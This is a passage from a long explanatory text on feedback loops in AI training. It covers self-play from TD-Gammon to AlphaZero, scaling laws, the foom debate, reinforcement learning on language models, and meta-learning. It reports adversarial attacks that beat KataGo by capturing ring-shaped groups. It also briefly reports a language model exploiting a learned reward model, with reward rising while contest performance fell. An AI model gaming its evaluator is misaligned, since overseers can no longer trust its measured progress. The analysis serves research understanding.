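Here Yₜ is the network's estimate at move t, and the sum runs over all moves up to t. The gradient ∇Yₖ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate at move k. The constant α sets the size of the step, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a correction affects earlier estimates. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning, and after the next move only 50%. The rule lowers the 60% estimate and, by smaller amounts, the ones before it. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so all the estimates ultimately depend on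 who won.

After 200,000 games, a network that received only the raw board position played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Adding features he had designed by hand made it much stronger. Version 2.1 of TD-Gammon lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Experts abandoned an opening move they had favoured for 30 years after the program's analysis showed a better one.

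Tesauro thought the dice had helped because they forced the program into a wide variety of positions. He warned that in a game without dice, a program playing itself might see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against its own play.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

Go has no dice and far more possible positions than backgammon. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from random play, without human games. The program repeats five steps.

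1. A neural network with parameters θ takes a position and returns two things: a probability p for each possible move, and an estimate v of who will win.
2. Before each move, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it. The search returns new move probabilities π, based on how often it tried each move.
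3. The program chooses its moves according to π until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts θ to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

The training step reduces this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong winner, and the second is large when the network's move choices differ from the search's. The third penalizes large parameters.

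Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. The search finds that A loses a group of stones six moves later, so it uses 70% of its simulations on B. Training then raises the network's probability for B in similar positions. In later games, the search looks at B early and can use more of its simulations to examine what comes next. It finds moves it would have missed before, although its formula and number of simulations are the same.

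The search looks further ahead than the network does, and a better network improves the search, so each round has better training targets than the last. The network still plays much better with search than without it, even after long training. At the end of a 40-day run, it had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games.

People had fixed everything else. They supplied the rules and the scoring, designed the network around the 19 × 19 board, borrowed its architecture from image recognition, and wrote the update rule, though other researchers have since used machines to search for such rules. An automated tuner chose some of the search settings before the run. Self-play still differs from training on a fixed collection of games, because the current player generates the data, which improve as it does. Feedback can therefore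 be strong even when the learning algorithm stays the same.

### How fast and how far it went

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A later 40-day run used a network twice as deep and produced 29 million games.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then simplified the method and applied it to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The resulting program, AlphaZero, used almost the same settings for all three games. It played chess against Stockfish and shogi against Elmo, both of which had won computer championships.

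| Run | Overtook | Match after training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | AlphaGo Lee, after 36 hours | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo, in under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

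These times are short partly because DeepMind used so much hardware. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's AI chips, so the four hours it took to overtake Stockfish amount to 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain that each iteration made the program slightly stronger and its games slightly better as training material. Their graph of the 40-day run shows the program's rating rising smoothly, steeply in the first few days and much more slowly afterwards, so better training games did not sustain the early pace.

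### What more computing power buys

Researchers can repeat such runs hundreds of times with smaller games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Each run followed an S-shaped curve from random play to a plateau. Jones then took the best rating that any network reached at each level of training compute. Where this best rating was still rising, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games.

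There were no sudden jumps that might have marked a key insight. The compute needed for perfect play grew sevenfold with each step in board size, so the largest board needed about 118,000 times as much as the smallest. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well. Training could also replace some of the search done during a game. A player with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

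Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same kind of relationship in Connect Four and Pentago, a game of getting five in a row. They measured playing strength on a scale where a player twice as strong as its opponent wins two games for each one it loses. Strength then grows as a power of training compute C:

strength ∝ Cᵅ

The exponent α was 0.55 in both games. Jones's data for Hex give about 1.3, and Neumann and Gros do not know why the exponents differ. Strength stopped following the power law only when the programs came close to perfect play.

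These exponents measure the strength of the feedback. If the hardware stays the same, total compute grows in proportion to time, so strength grows as tᵅ. In the growth equation from the previous section, dA/dt = cAʳ, this corresponds to r = 1 − 1/α. That is about 0.2 for Hex and −0.8 for the other two games, well below 1, where growth becomes exponential. Self-play has a feedback loop, but in these games it does not make percentage growth accelerate.

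Even these figures overstate how much a fixed learner improves, because the frontier includes networks of different sizes. Neumann and Gros found that the best network size grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.6, so ten times the compute requires about four times as many parameters. Any single network eventually plateaus, and someone has to choose the larger one.

Making the network larger can also weaken play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that in checkers and in Oware, a game of capturing seeds, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Both games tend to end in a fairly small set of positions, which therefore appear very often in the training data. The larger networks got better at these late positions and worse at the early ones, which matter more. Oware still had room for improvement, because changing the learner's training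 settings produced players with higher ratings than enlarging the network had.

### What superhuman Go programs failed to learn

A program can also reach a very high rating and still have a serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports one in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. An attacking program trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

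The attacker plays Go poorly enough that most amateurs could beat it. It beats KataGo mainly by letting KataGo's stones form a large ring and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo fails to detect until too late. More search helps KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned to win with the same method, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

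KataGo's developer added examples of the trick to its training, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a new attacker that won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even when that version used a lot of search. They also put a KataGo network through nine rounds of training against successive new attackers. The network learned to beat those attackers, but another one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games at a moderate level of search. Using a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either, which leaves self-play as a likely cause.

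That would fit Tesauro's warning. If both sides misjudge ring-shaped groups the same way, neither exploits the mistake, and the game results provide little training signal to correct it. Ratings from games between similar programs don't reveal the problem either. An Elo rating assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Here the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. KataGo is far better than people at ordinary Go, but its rating is weak evidence of how well it plays positions that its opponents never bring about.

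### The 2017 argument about takeoff

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge, and components from many specialized firms, to matter more than architecture. But AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and became stronger, with a fairly simple design from one laboratory. Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond human level in about two years. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

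Hanson replied that he had never doubted simple tools could be superhuman at particular tasks. Computers have long sorted lists and fitted statistical models better than people can. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool, and still expected broad abilities to need complicated combinations of many tools. He argued that success at Go was very little evidence about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy.

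Yudkowsky's evidence combines two kinds of progress. During the three-day run, only the player improved. Over the previous two years, DeepMind's researchers had improved the learner. In their paper, they measured the gain by training networks of the old and new designs on the same games and combining each with the same search. Switching to a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the earlier program's two networks into one added about 600 more. This is good evidence that architecture matters, at least in Go, and it counts against Hanson's general view, but people made those changes at the speed of human research.

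The evidence about human knowledge is less clear. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. Its rating was 4,858, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. Most of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee was therefore possible without discarding human knowledge.

Yudkowsky compared AlphaGo Zero's three days of training with the centuries people took to learn Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues put humanity's experience at millions of games, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in those three days. On that rough count, its main advantage was playing much faster, rather than learning far more from each game. A system that had to wait for a laboratory experiment or a customer's decision would lose most of this advantage.

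Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero's success was narrow, but "one more tool" understates it. Two months after the exchange, AlphaZero used the same learner to master three games. DeepMind trained a separate network from random parameters for each game, so nothing the chess player learned helped the shogi player. Training made AlphaZero far better at chess but did not improve its ability to produce a good learner.

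AlphaGo Zero therefore supports one part of Yudkowsky's case, that a fixed learner can quickly pass human ability. It provides no evidence about k, the return on reinvesting improvements, because the program never used its gains to improve its own design. Yudkowsky later wrote that if ordinary training can take AI past human level in interesting ways, it becomes more plausible that AI will stay for a while at levels short of superintelligence, which points the other way from his 2008 forecast.

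### Why the loop works in games

Samuel chose checkers because it has definite rules and a definite goal, and he noted that many problems of economic importance lack definite rules. AlphaGo Zero depends on the same conditions. Its search uses exact rules to work out the position each move leads to. Because it must play millions of games, it also needs a simulator that uses very little computation per game. Each game must have a clear winner, because z is the only information about success that comes from outside the network and its search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe their method as most directly suited to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the whole position.

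Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage. A beginner who plays only a champion always loses and learns little from the results. Two equal players each win about half the time, so the results keep giving useful information.

Few activities outside games meet all these conditions. Tesauro pointed out that a program learning to trade has a limited amount of market history and cannot generate more, while a robot has to learn what its motor commands will do. Formal mathematics comes closer. A proof checker applies exact rules, gives a definite verdict and takes little compute, and DeepMind's AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's method to it. Programming has similar advantages, although a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. But neither proving theorems nor writing code involves an opponent, so the learner needs another source of problems that are hard enough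 to teach it something and easy enough to solve. One approach is to have language models generate their own problems.

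## Reinforcement learning on language models

When AI companies apply reinforcement learning to language models, they usually train the model on problems whose answers a program can check, instead of against an opponent. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program checks them, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. The learning algorithm stays fixed, as it does in AlphaZero, but the model learns some skills that people use to build AI.

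### Learning from a group of attempts

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each according to probabilities that its parameters determine. A common rule for updating those parameters in reinforcement learning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

1. The model writes several different answers to the same problem.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward r, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics the checker compares the final result with a known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.
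3. The rule compares each reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

4. Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. The rule limits the size of each change, and often includes a penalty for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage A of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training therefore makes the two correct answers much more likely and the six wrong ones slightly less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same A, so when a correct answer contains a mistake and its correction, training reinforces both.

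| Correct answers out of 8 | A for each correct answer | A for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | |

When all eight attempts at a problem fail, each score equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems most in need of new reasoning therefore provide no signal. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success.

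The learner is fixed because the update rule and the checker stay the same throughout training. The set of problems is usually fixed too. These problems don't get harder as the model improves, as a self-play opponent would, so eventually most groups of sampled answers are entirely correct.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes such a run in unusual detail. The researchers started from a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning without first training it on worked solutions. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The reward depended only on whether the final result was correct and the answer followed the required format.

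The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7%. The model's answers became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. The researchers had not trained it to check its own work, but checking presumably made correct answers more likely, so the reward favoured checking.

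The run took 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000, not counting earlier experiments. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put this at 3.75% of the compute used to train the base model. A small amount of additional compute therefore produced a very large gain on this test. People also improved the learner partway through the run. After 8,200 steps, they doubled the maximum answer length, and both answer length and accuracy jumped.

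The gains were uneven even within programming. DeepSeek had also built an ordinary assistant, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model. R1-Zero's rating in programming contests was 1,444, against 1,134 for V3. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, R1-Zero scored 43.2% and V3 scored 42.0%. On Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing in several languages, R1-Zero scored 12.2%, against 49.6% for V3. DeepSeek's final model, R1, had further training that included software-engineering data, and it scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 53.3% on Aider-Polyglot.

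Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that the base model already had great potential, and that the key to unlocking it was hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute. People supplied the questions, the verifier and the compute.

### How the gains flatten

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance depends on reinforcement-learning compute C. They fitted the share of correct answers, R, with a curve that levels off:

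R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘ/C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is now the ceiling that the score approaches, Cₘ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, a run achieves 50% of the possible gain with Cₘ of compute, 67% with twice as much, 80% with four times as much, and 89% with eight times as much.

When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, the curve closely matched the next 50,000. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained with the researchers' best recipe, the fitted curve rises towards 61% on unseen problems of the kind used in training as compute increases, but never exceeds it.

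Changing the learner can raise the ceiling, A. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Using a different loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) also raised it substantially. Other changes, such as reordering the problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

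Some methods that looked better in short runs levelled off at lower performance and did worse in long ones. One improver could therefore win a matched-improver test on training recipes at a small budget and lose it at a large one.

Some runs may not level off within a practical range. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of their runs, one with a ceiling and one that rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable. When they extended training to 350 steps, a run on mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while a run on mathematics and code began to level off. Even without a ceiling, returns diminish. On constant hardware, if one gain takes a day, the next gain of the same size takes two days and the one after that four.

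AI companies have made up for this by spending more. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's models o1 and o3. This opportunity is partly one-off, because reinforcement learning started as a small share of total training costs. A run ten times as large as R1-Zero's would still cost less than half as much as training the base model, but another tenfold increase would make it almost four times as expensive as the base model.

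### New abilities or more reliable ones

A rising score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more often solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model's chance of solving a problem on one attempt is p, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

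On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when given one attempt per problem, but the base models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell. The base models could solve nearly every problem that the trained models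 could, and they assigned high probability to the trained models' answers.

A model may guess a number correctly if it has enough tries, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. In one set of 25, the base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because code has to pass many tests. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did increase the range of problems it could solve.

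Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. ProRL, another 2025 study, reported that prolonged training extended what models could solve, especially where the base model was weak. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reported that simply continuing a run could make programming scores plateau or drop sharply, and that researchers had to reset the optimizer and the reference copy of the model to restore progress.

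Results from 2026 suggest that both sides described real effects. Cheng and colleagues most often found that accuracy rose at one attempt and fell at 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task their base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% at one attempt and from 34% to 51% at 1,024. On another test, adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change.

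They also showed mathematically that even a higher success rate within 1,024 attempts does not require a new strategy. If a model uses the right strategy once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of using it in 1,024. If training raises the frequency to once in 100, success becomes almost certain. When they compared solutions directly, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same problem. This is weak evidence that the strategies were new, because a strategy the base model uses 3% of the time will often not appear in 16 answers.

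Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the source of the gain within individual answers. They had a base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME problems. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% on its own. Making it favour its own most probable answers more strongly brought no consistent gain on these problems. So training had changed a small number of decisions, many of them in ways the base model would not have preferred, and the base model could write most of what followed.

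Several experiments test whether training can teach models to combine old skills into new ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and puzzles with unfamiliar calculation structures. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A small model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

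There are limits to what reinforcement learning can teach a model. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that a model learned to solve longer chains only if its earlier training had included some short ones, even though it already had all the separate skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of solution from the one practised. Theoretical work discussed in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) also suggests that, in many settings, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already has a reasonable chance of giving good answers.

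The dispute is therefore partly about how rare an ability can be before it counts as absent. AlphaZero began with random moves, so it also had some tiny chance of playing a brilliant game before training. A skill that succeeds once in a million attempts is rarely useful, so training that makes it routine adds something important. Yue and colleagues did show that the short runs common in 2025 mostly increased the frequency of successes that were already fairly easy to find. Later controlled experiments also used modest models, with at most 14 billion parameters in Cheng and colleagues' case, so they are weaker evidence about the largest runs at leading companies.

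### Models that set their own problems and rewards

A model could write new problems when a fixed set runs out of useful ones. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two systems from 2025, do this without human-written training problems. In Absolute Zero, one model proposes small programming puzzles and solves them, and the system checks the answers by running the code. R-Zero uses two copies of a model, a challenger and a solver. It has no outside answer key, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

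Such systems often reward the proposer for problems that the solver gets right about half the time, because under the group-average rule the solver learns only when some attempts succeed and others fail. At a 50% success rate, eight attempts almost always include both. At 99%, all eight succeed 92% of the time.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that this is a model generating its own curriculum rather than true self-play, because neither side wins at the other's expense. On three kinds of coding task, they found that the amount a model could learn from its self-generated data varied widely between rounds. They argue that continued progress needs outside information and a model whose capacity grows, for example through more parameters or more computation per answer. If the proposer has only the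 information the solver has, it can recombine that information into practice tasks but cannot add facts that both lack.

Some systems also generate their own rewards. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, the same model writes answers and judges them, so training can improve both its answers and its judgments. This is closer to an improver that is applied to itself, because training also changes the judge that supplies the rewards, but the update rule stays fixed.

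The judge's errors become part of the training. If a judge accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the model is right 20% of the time, 71% of the accepted answers are correct. On harder problems, where the model is right only 2% of the time, the figure falls to 17%, and training mostly reinforces mistakes. The judge's error rate is the same in both cases, but it is low enough only for the easier problems. R-Zero's majority vote has a similar problem, because it rewards a wrong answer whenever the solver gives that answer most often.

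When DeepSeek used a learned model of helpfulness as the evaluator in reinforcement learning, the language model learned to exploit it, and the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek avoided learned evaluators for reasoning problems and, in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

In a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues find that the more reliable the evaluator, the stronger the demonstrated self-improvement. They rank formal proof checkers highest and a model's unaided judgment of its own work lowest. Models can still improve with weak evaluators. Self-Verified Distillation, one method in the survey, improved a model's mathematics, science and programming by training it on solutions it had itself judged correct. But when verifier scores rise and accuracy does not, further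 rounds only add to the error. Other researchers have tried training the verifier as well, but it is still unclear whether this solves the problem or only shifts it to the verifier's training.

A reliable evaluator is also not enough. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on code, accuracy rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, although the reward came from a genuine check. Penalties for moving too far from the earlier model did not prevent the collapse. The optimization was at fault, so someone had to fix the learner.

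### When training on tasks produces a better improver

A language model can also help develop the learning process. R1-Zero could not change its own update rule during training, but a model trained the same way could later write code for the next training run. Reinforcement learning with a fixed update rule would then have improved a future improver. AlphaZero's skill at chess could not be used this way.

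Reinforcement learning could plausibly produce models that help improve the training process itself. The precision change that raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 fixed a numerical mismatch between two pieces of software, the kind of fault a skilled programming agent might find. But higher scores on mathematics and coding problems do not establish that a model can improve training. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems, the two models' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. R1-Zero improved greatly in programming contests but was barely better than V3 at fixing real software.

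Narrower coverage could even make a model a worse improver. If an agent can test 1,000 ideas using little compute and keep the best, the quality of its best idea matters more than the average quality. A base model with wider coverage might then beat the version trained with reinforcement learning. When each test requires a large training run, reliability on the first few attempts matters more.

To show that task training has improved an improver, researchers would have to run a matched-improver test on the model before (M₀) and after (M₁) reinforcement learning.

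1. Give both models the same training recipe to improve, with the same tools and compute. The compute has to include the text they generate, because trained models tend to write much longer answers.
2. Train identical copies of a third model with the two resulting recipes, at equal cost, and compare their scores on unseen tasks over several repeats.
3. If M₁'s recipe produces the better model, reinforcement learning has made M₁ a better improver. Whether it was worthwhile is a separate matter, which depends on what the compute spent on training M₁ would have achieved elsewhere.
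4. To find out whether the gain feeds back, train one successor with M₁'s recipe and another with M₀'s, again at equal cost. Then have both successors improve a common recipe, and compare the results as before.

The first three steps could show a single improvement to the improver. Only the fourth tests for a loop, because M₁'s recipe might produce a successor that is better at mathematics but no better at research.

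Such a test would take a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 GPU-hours for each run that tested one component of their recipe. Testing three recipes from each of two improvers at that scale would take 96,000 GPU-hours, nearly as much as training R1-Zero. Stopping each run halfway and predicting the rest from a fitted curve could roughly halve the compute, provided the new recipes are as predictable as the old ones.

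Companies can also improve their models repeatedly without getting better at improving them. Chen and colleagues describe an industrial training process in which a model kept its learned behaviours from one round to the next, but no knowledge accumulated about how to run the next round. They call this "scientific amnesia".

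## Meta-learning and learned learning algorithms

Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks to improve how it learns new ones. How much this could speed up AI development depends on how much new tasks can differ from the training tasks and still benefit, and on whether the improved learning ever helps the outer loop, the process that improves how the system learns.

### Early attempts

Schmidhuber (1987), in the thesis *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, proposed that a system should treat every problem as at least two: solving it, and improving the strategies it uses to solve it. The system should also improve its methods for improving strategies, with no limit on the number of levels. One design used genetic programming, in which programs mutate and recombine and the better ones survive. A second level would evolve better methods of evolution, a third would do the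 same for the second, and so on. Schmidhuber (2017) calls this the first concrete design for recursively self-improving AI, but the thesis was more modest. Its experiments, with a small programming language that could extend itself, showed no concrete case of self-reference, and Schmidhuber judged the available computers too weak to make one likely.

Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993) describes a neural network that can observe and change its own weights, so it could in principle run and improve its own learning algorithm.

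Working results came from a simpler arrangement with a single, fixed outer loop. In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (2001), Steven Younger, Sepp Hochreiter and Peter Conwell used ordinary gradient descent to train recurrent networks to learn. A recurrent network passes signals from each step to the next, so it can store what it has seen without changing its weights. They gave such a network a series of inputs to an unknown function, each accompanied by the correct answer to the previous input, and periodically switched to another function. To predict well, the network had to work out the current function from the examples.

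After training, one network could identify any of the 16 functions of two binary inputs in about ten steps. That is close to the best possible, because seeing all four input combinations takes a little over eight random examples on average. Training the network took about 20 million examples. It stored the functions as a four-digit binary code, which works only when there are few functions to distinguish.

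A larger network learned quadratic functions, which have six unknown coefficients, from about 30 examples. It also produced a signal that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples seen. The researchers believe this signal gave early errors more influence, much as engineers use large steps early in training and smaller ones later.

### MAML and the choice of a starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, which looks for a starting point θ from which one or a few steps of gradient descent, on a handful of examples, will solve a new task. The inner loop takes such a step on each task i:

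θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss, or error, on task i, and α is the step size. The outer loop then moves the starting point to reduce the loss that remains after the inner step:

θ ← θ − β ∇θ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

The outer loop measures this loss on fresh examples from the same task, so a starting point that leads the model to memorize its few training examples gets a high loss.

Suppose a model with one parameter, θ, has two tasks with losses L_A = θ² and L_B = 4(θ − 10)². Ordinary training on both together settles at θ = 8. With α = 0.1, an inner step from 8 leads to 6.4 on task A and 9.6 on task B. The gradient of the total loss after the inner step with respect to the starting point is 9.6, so with β = 0.1 the outer loop moves the starting point from 8 to 7.04. Further outer steps bring it to 2.

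| Starting point | Total loss before the inner step | Total loss after it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (ordinary training) | 80 | 41.6 |
| 2 (MAML) | 260 | 12.8 |

MAML's starting point is much worse before any learning but much better after one step. An inner step covers 80% of the distance to the best value on task B but only 20% on task A, so it is better to start near A's best value.

In one standard test, MiniImageNet, a model is given one labelled image from each of five new classes and must sort other images into those classes. Guessing scores 20%. Fine-tuning a conventionally trained network scored 28.9%, a system with a learned update rule scored 43.4%, and MAML scored 48.7%. A version of MAML that needs less computation, because it leaves out how the inner gradient changes with the starting point, scored 48.1%.

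A simpler experiment suggests where the gain came from. After training on many sine waves, the model could fit a new one from a few points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it could predict the curve in the other half. This is possible only if one already knows that the curve is a sine wave, so the starting parameters must have contained that knowledge.

### Fast learning or reused features

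In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu et al. (2019) tested whether networks trained with MAML learn new tasks quickly or mostly reuse features they had already learned. After training the networks, they froze some layers while the rest adapted to new tasks. Freezing all but the final layer lowered accuracy on MiniImageNet only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one image per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five.

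The final layer has to change between tasks because the labels change. Its first output may mean "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. But even this layer was unnecessary at test time. When the researchers removed it and matched each new image to the labelled images with the most similar features, accuracy was 48.0% with one labelled image per class. A version of MAML that adapted only the final layer, in both training and testing, did about as well as the original and trained 1.7 times as fast.

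The outer loop still helped, since a network trained with MAML scored 48.4%, compared with 39.7% for one trained on ordinary image classification and using the same matching method. But it mostly produced useful knowledge about images rather than a faster way of acquiring it, a difference that a score after a few examples cannot show.

MiniImageNet also makes reuse easy, because its training and test classes come from the same collection. BOIL, a later method, adapts the earlier layers and freezes the last one, the opposite of the simplified MAML. According to *Meta-ticket* (2022), BOIL outperforms both versions of MAML when the test images come from a different dataset. So adapting the earlier layers instead of reusing them seems to matter more as tasks become less like those in training, which is also when a better learner would be most valuable.

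Finding a good starting point for learning about images or sine waves does nothing to help MAML's outer loop find the next one.

### RL² and learning in a network's activations

In MAML, people choose the inner update rule, whereas *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) lets a recurrent network develop its own. The RL² training procedure has four steps.

1. A program draws a new task, such as a row of slot machines with unknown odds, and clears the network's internal state.
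2. At each moment the network receives what it currently observes, its last action, the reward, and a signal that says whether an episode has just ended. It then chooses an action.
3. The network plays several episodes of the same task, and its internal state carries over from one to the next.
4. After many tasks, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called TRPO adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes of a task.

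In symbols, the internal state h changes according to

hₜ₊₁ = g_w(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ, rₜ)

where s, a and r are the observation, action and reward. While the network works on a task, its weights w stay constant and only h changes. The state h therefore plays the part that parameters play in ordinary learning, and w plays the part of the learning algorithm. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, nobody has to tell the network to explore. Trying an unfamiliar machine may lose a coin now, but it can raise the total over the remaining pulls, and the total is what TRPO rewards.

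| Average total reward | Random choice | Best human-designed method | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
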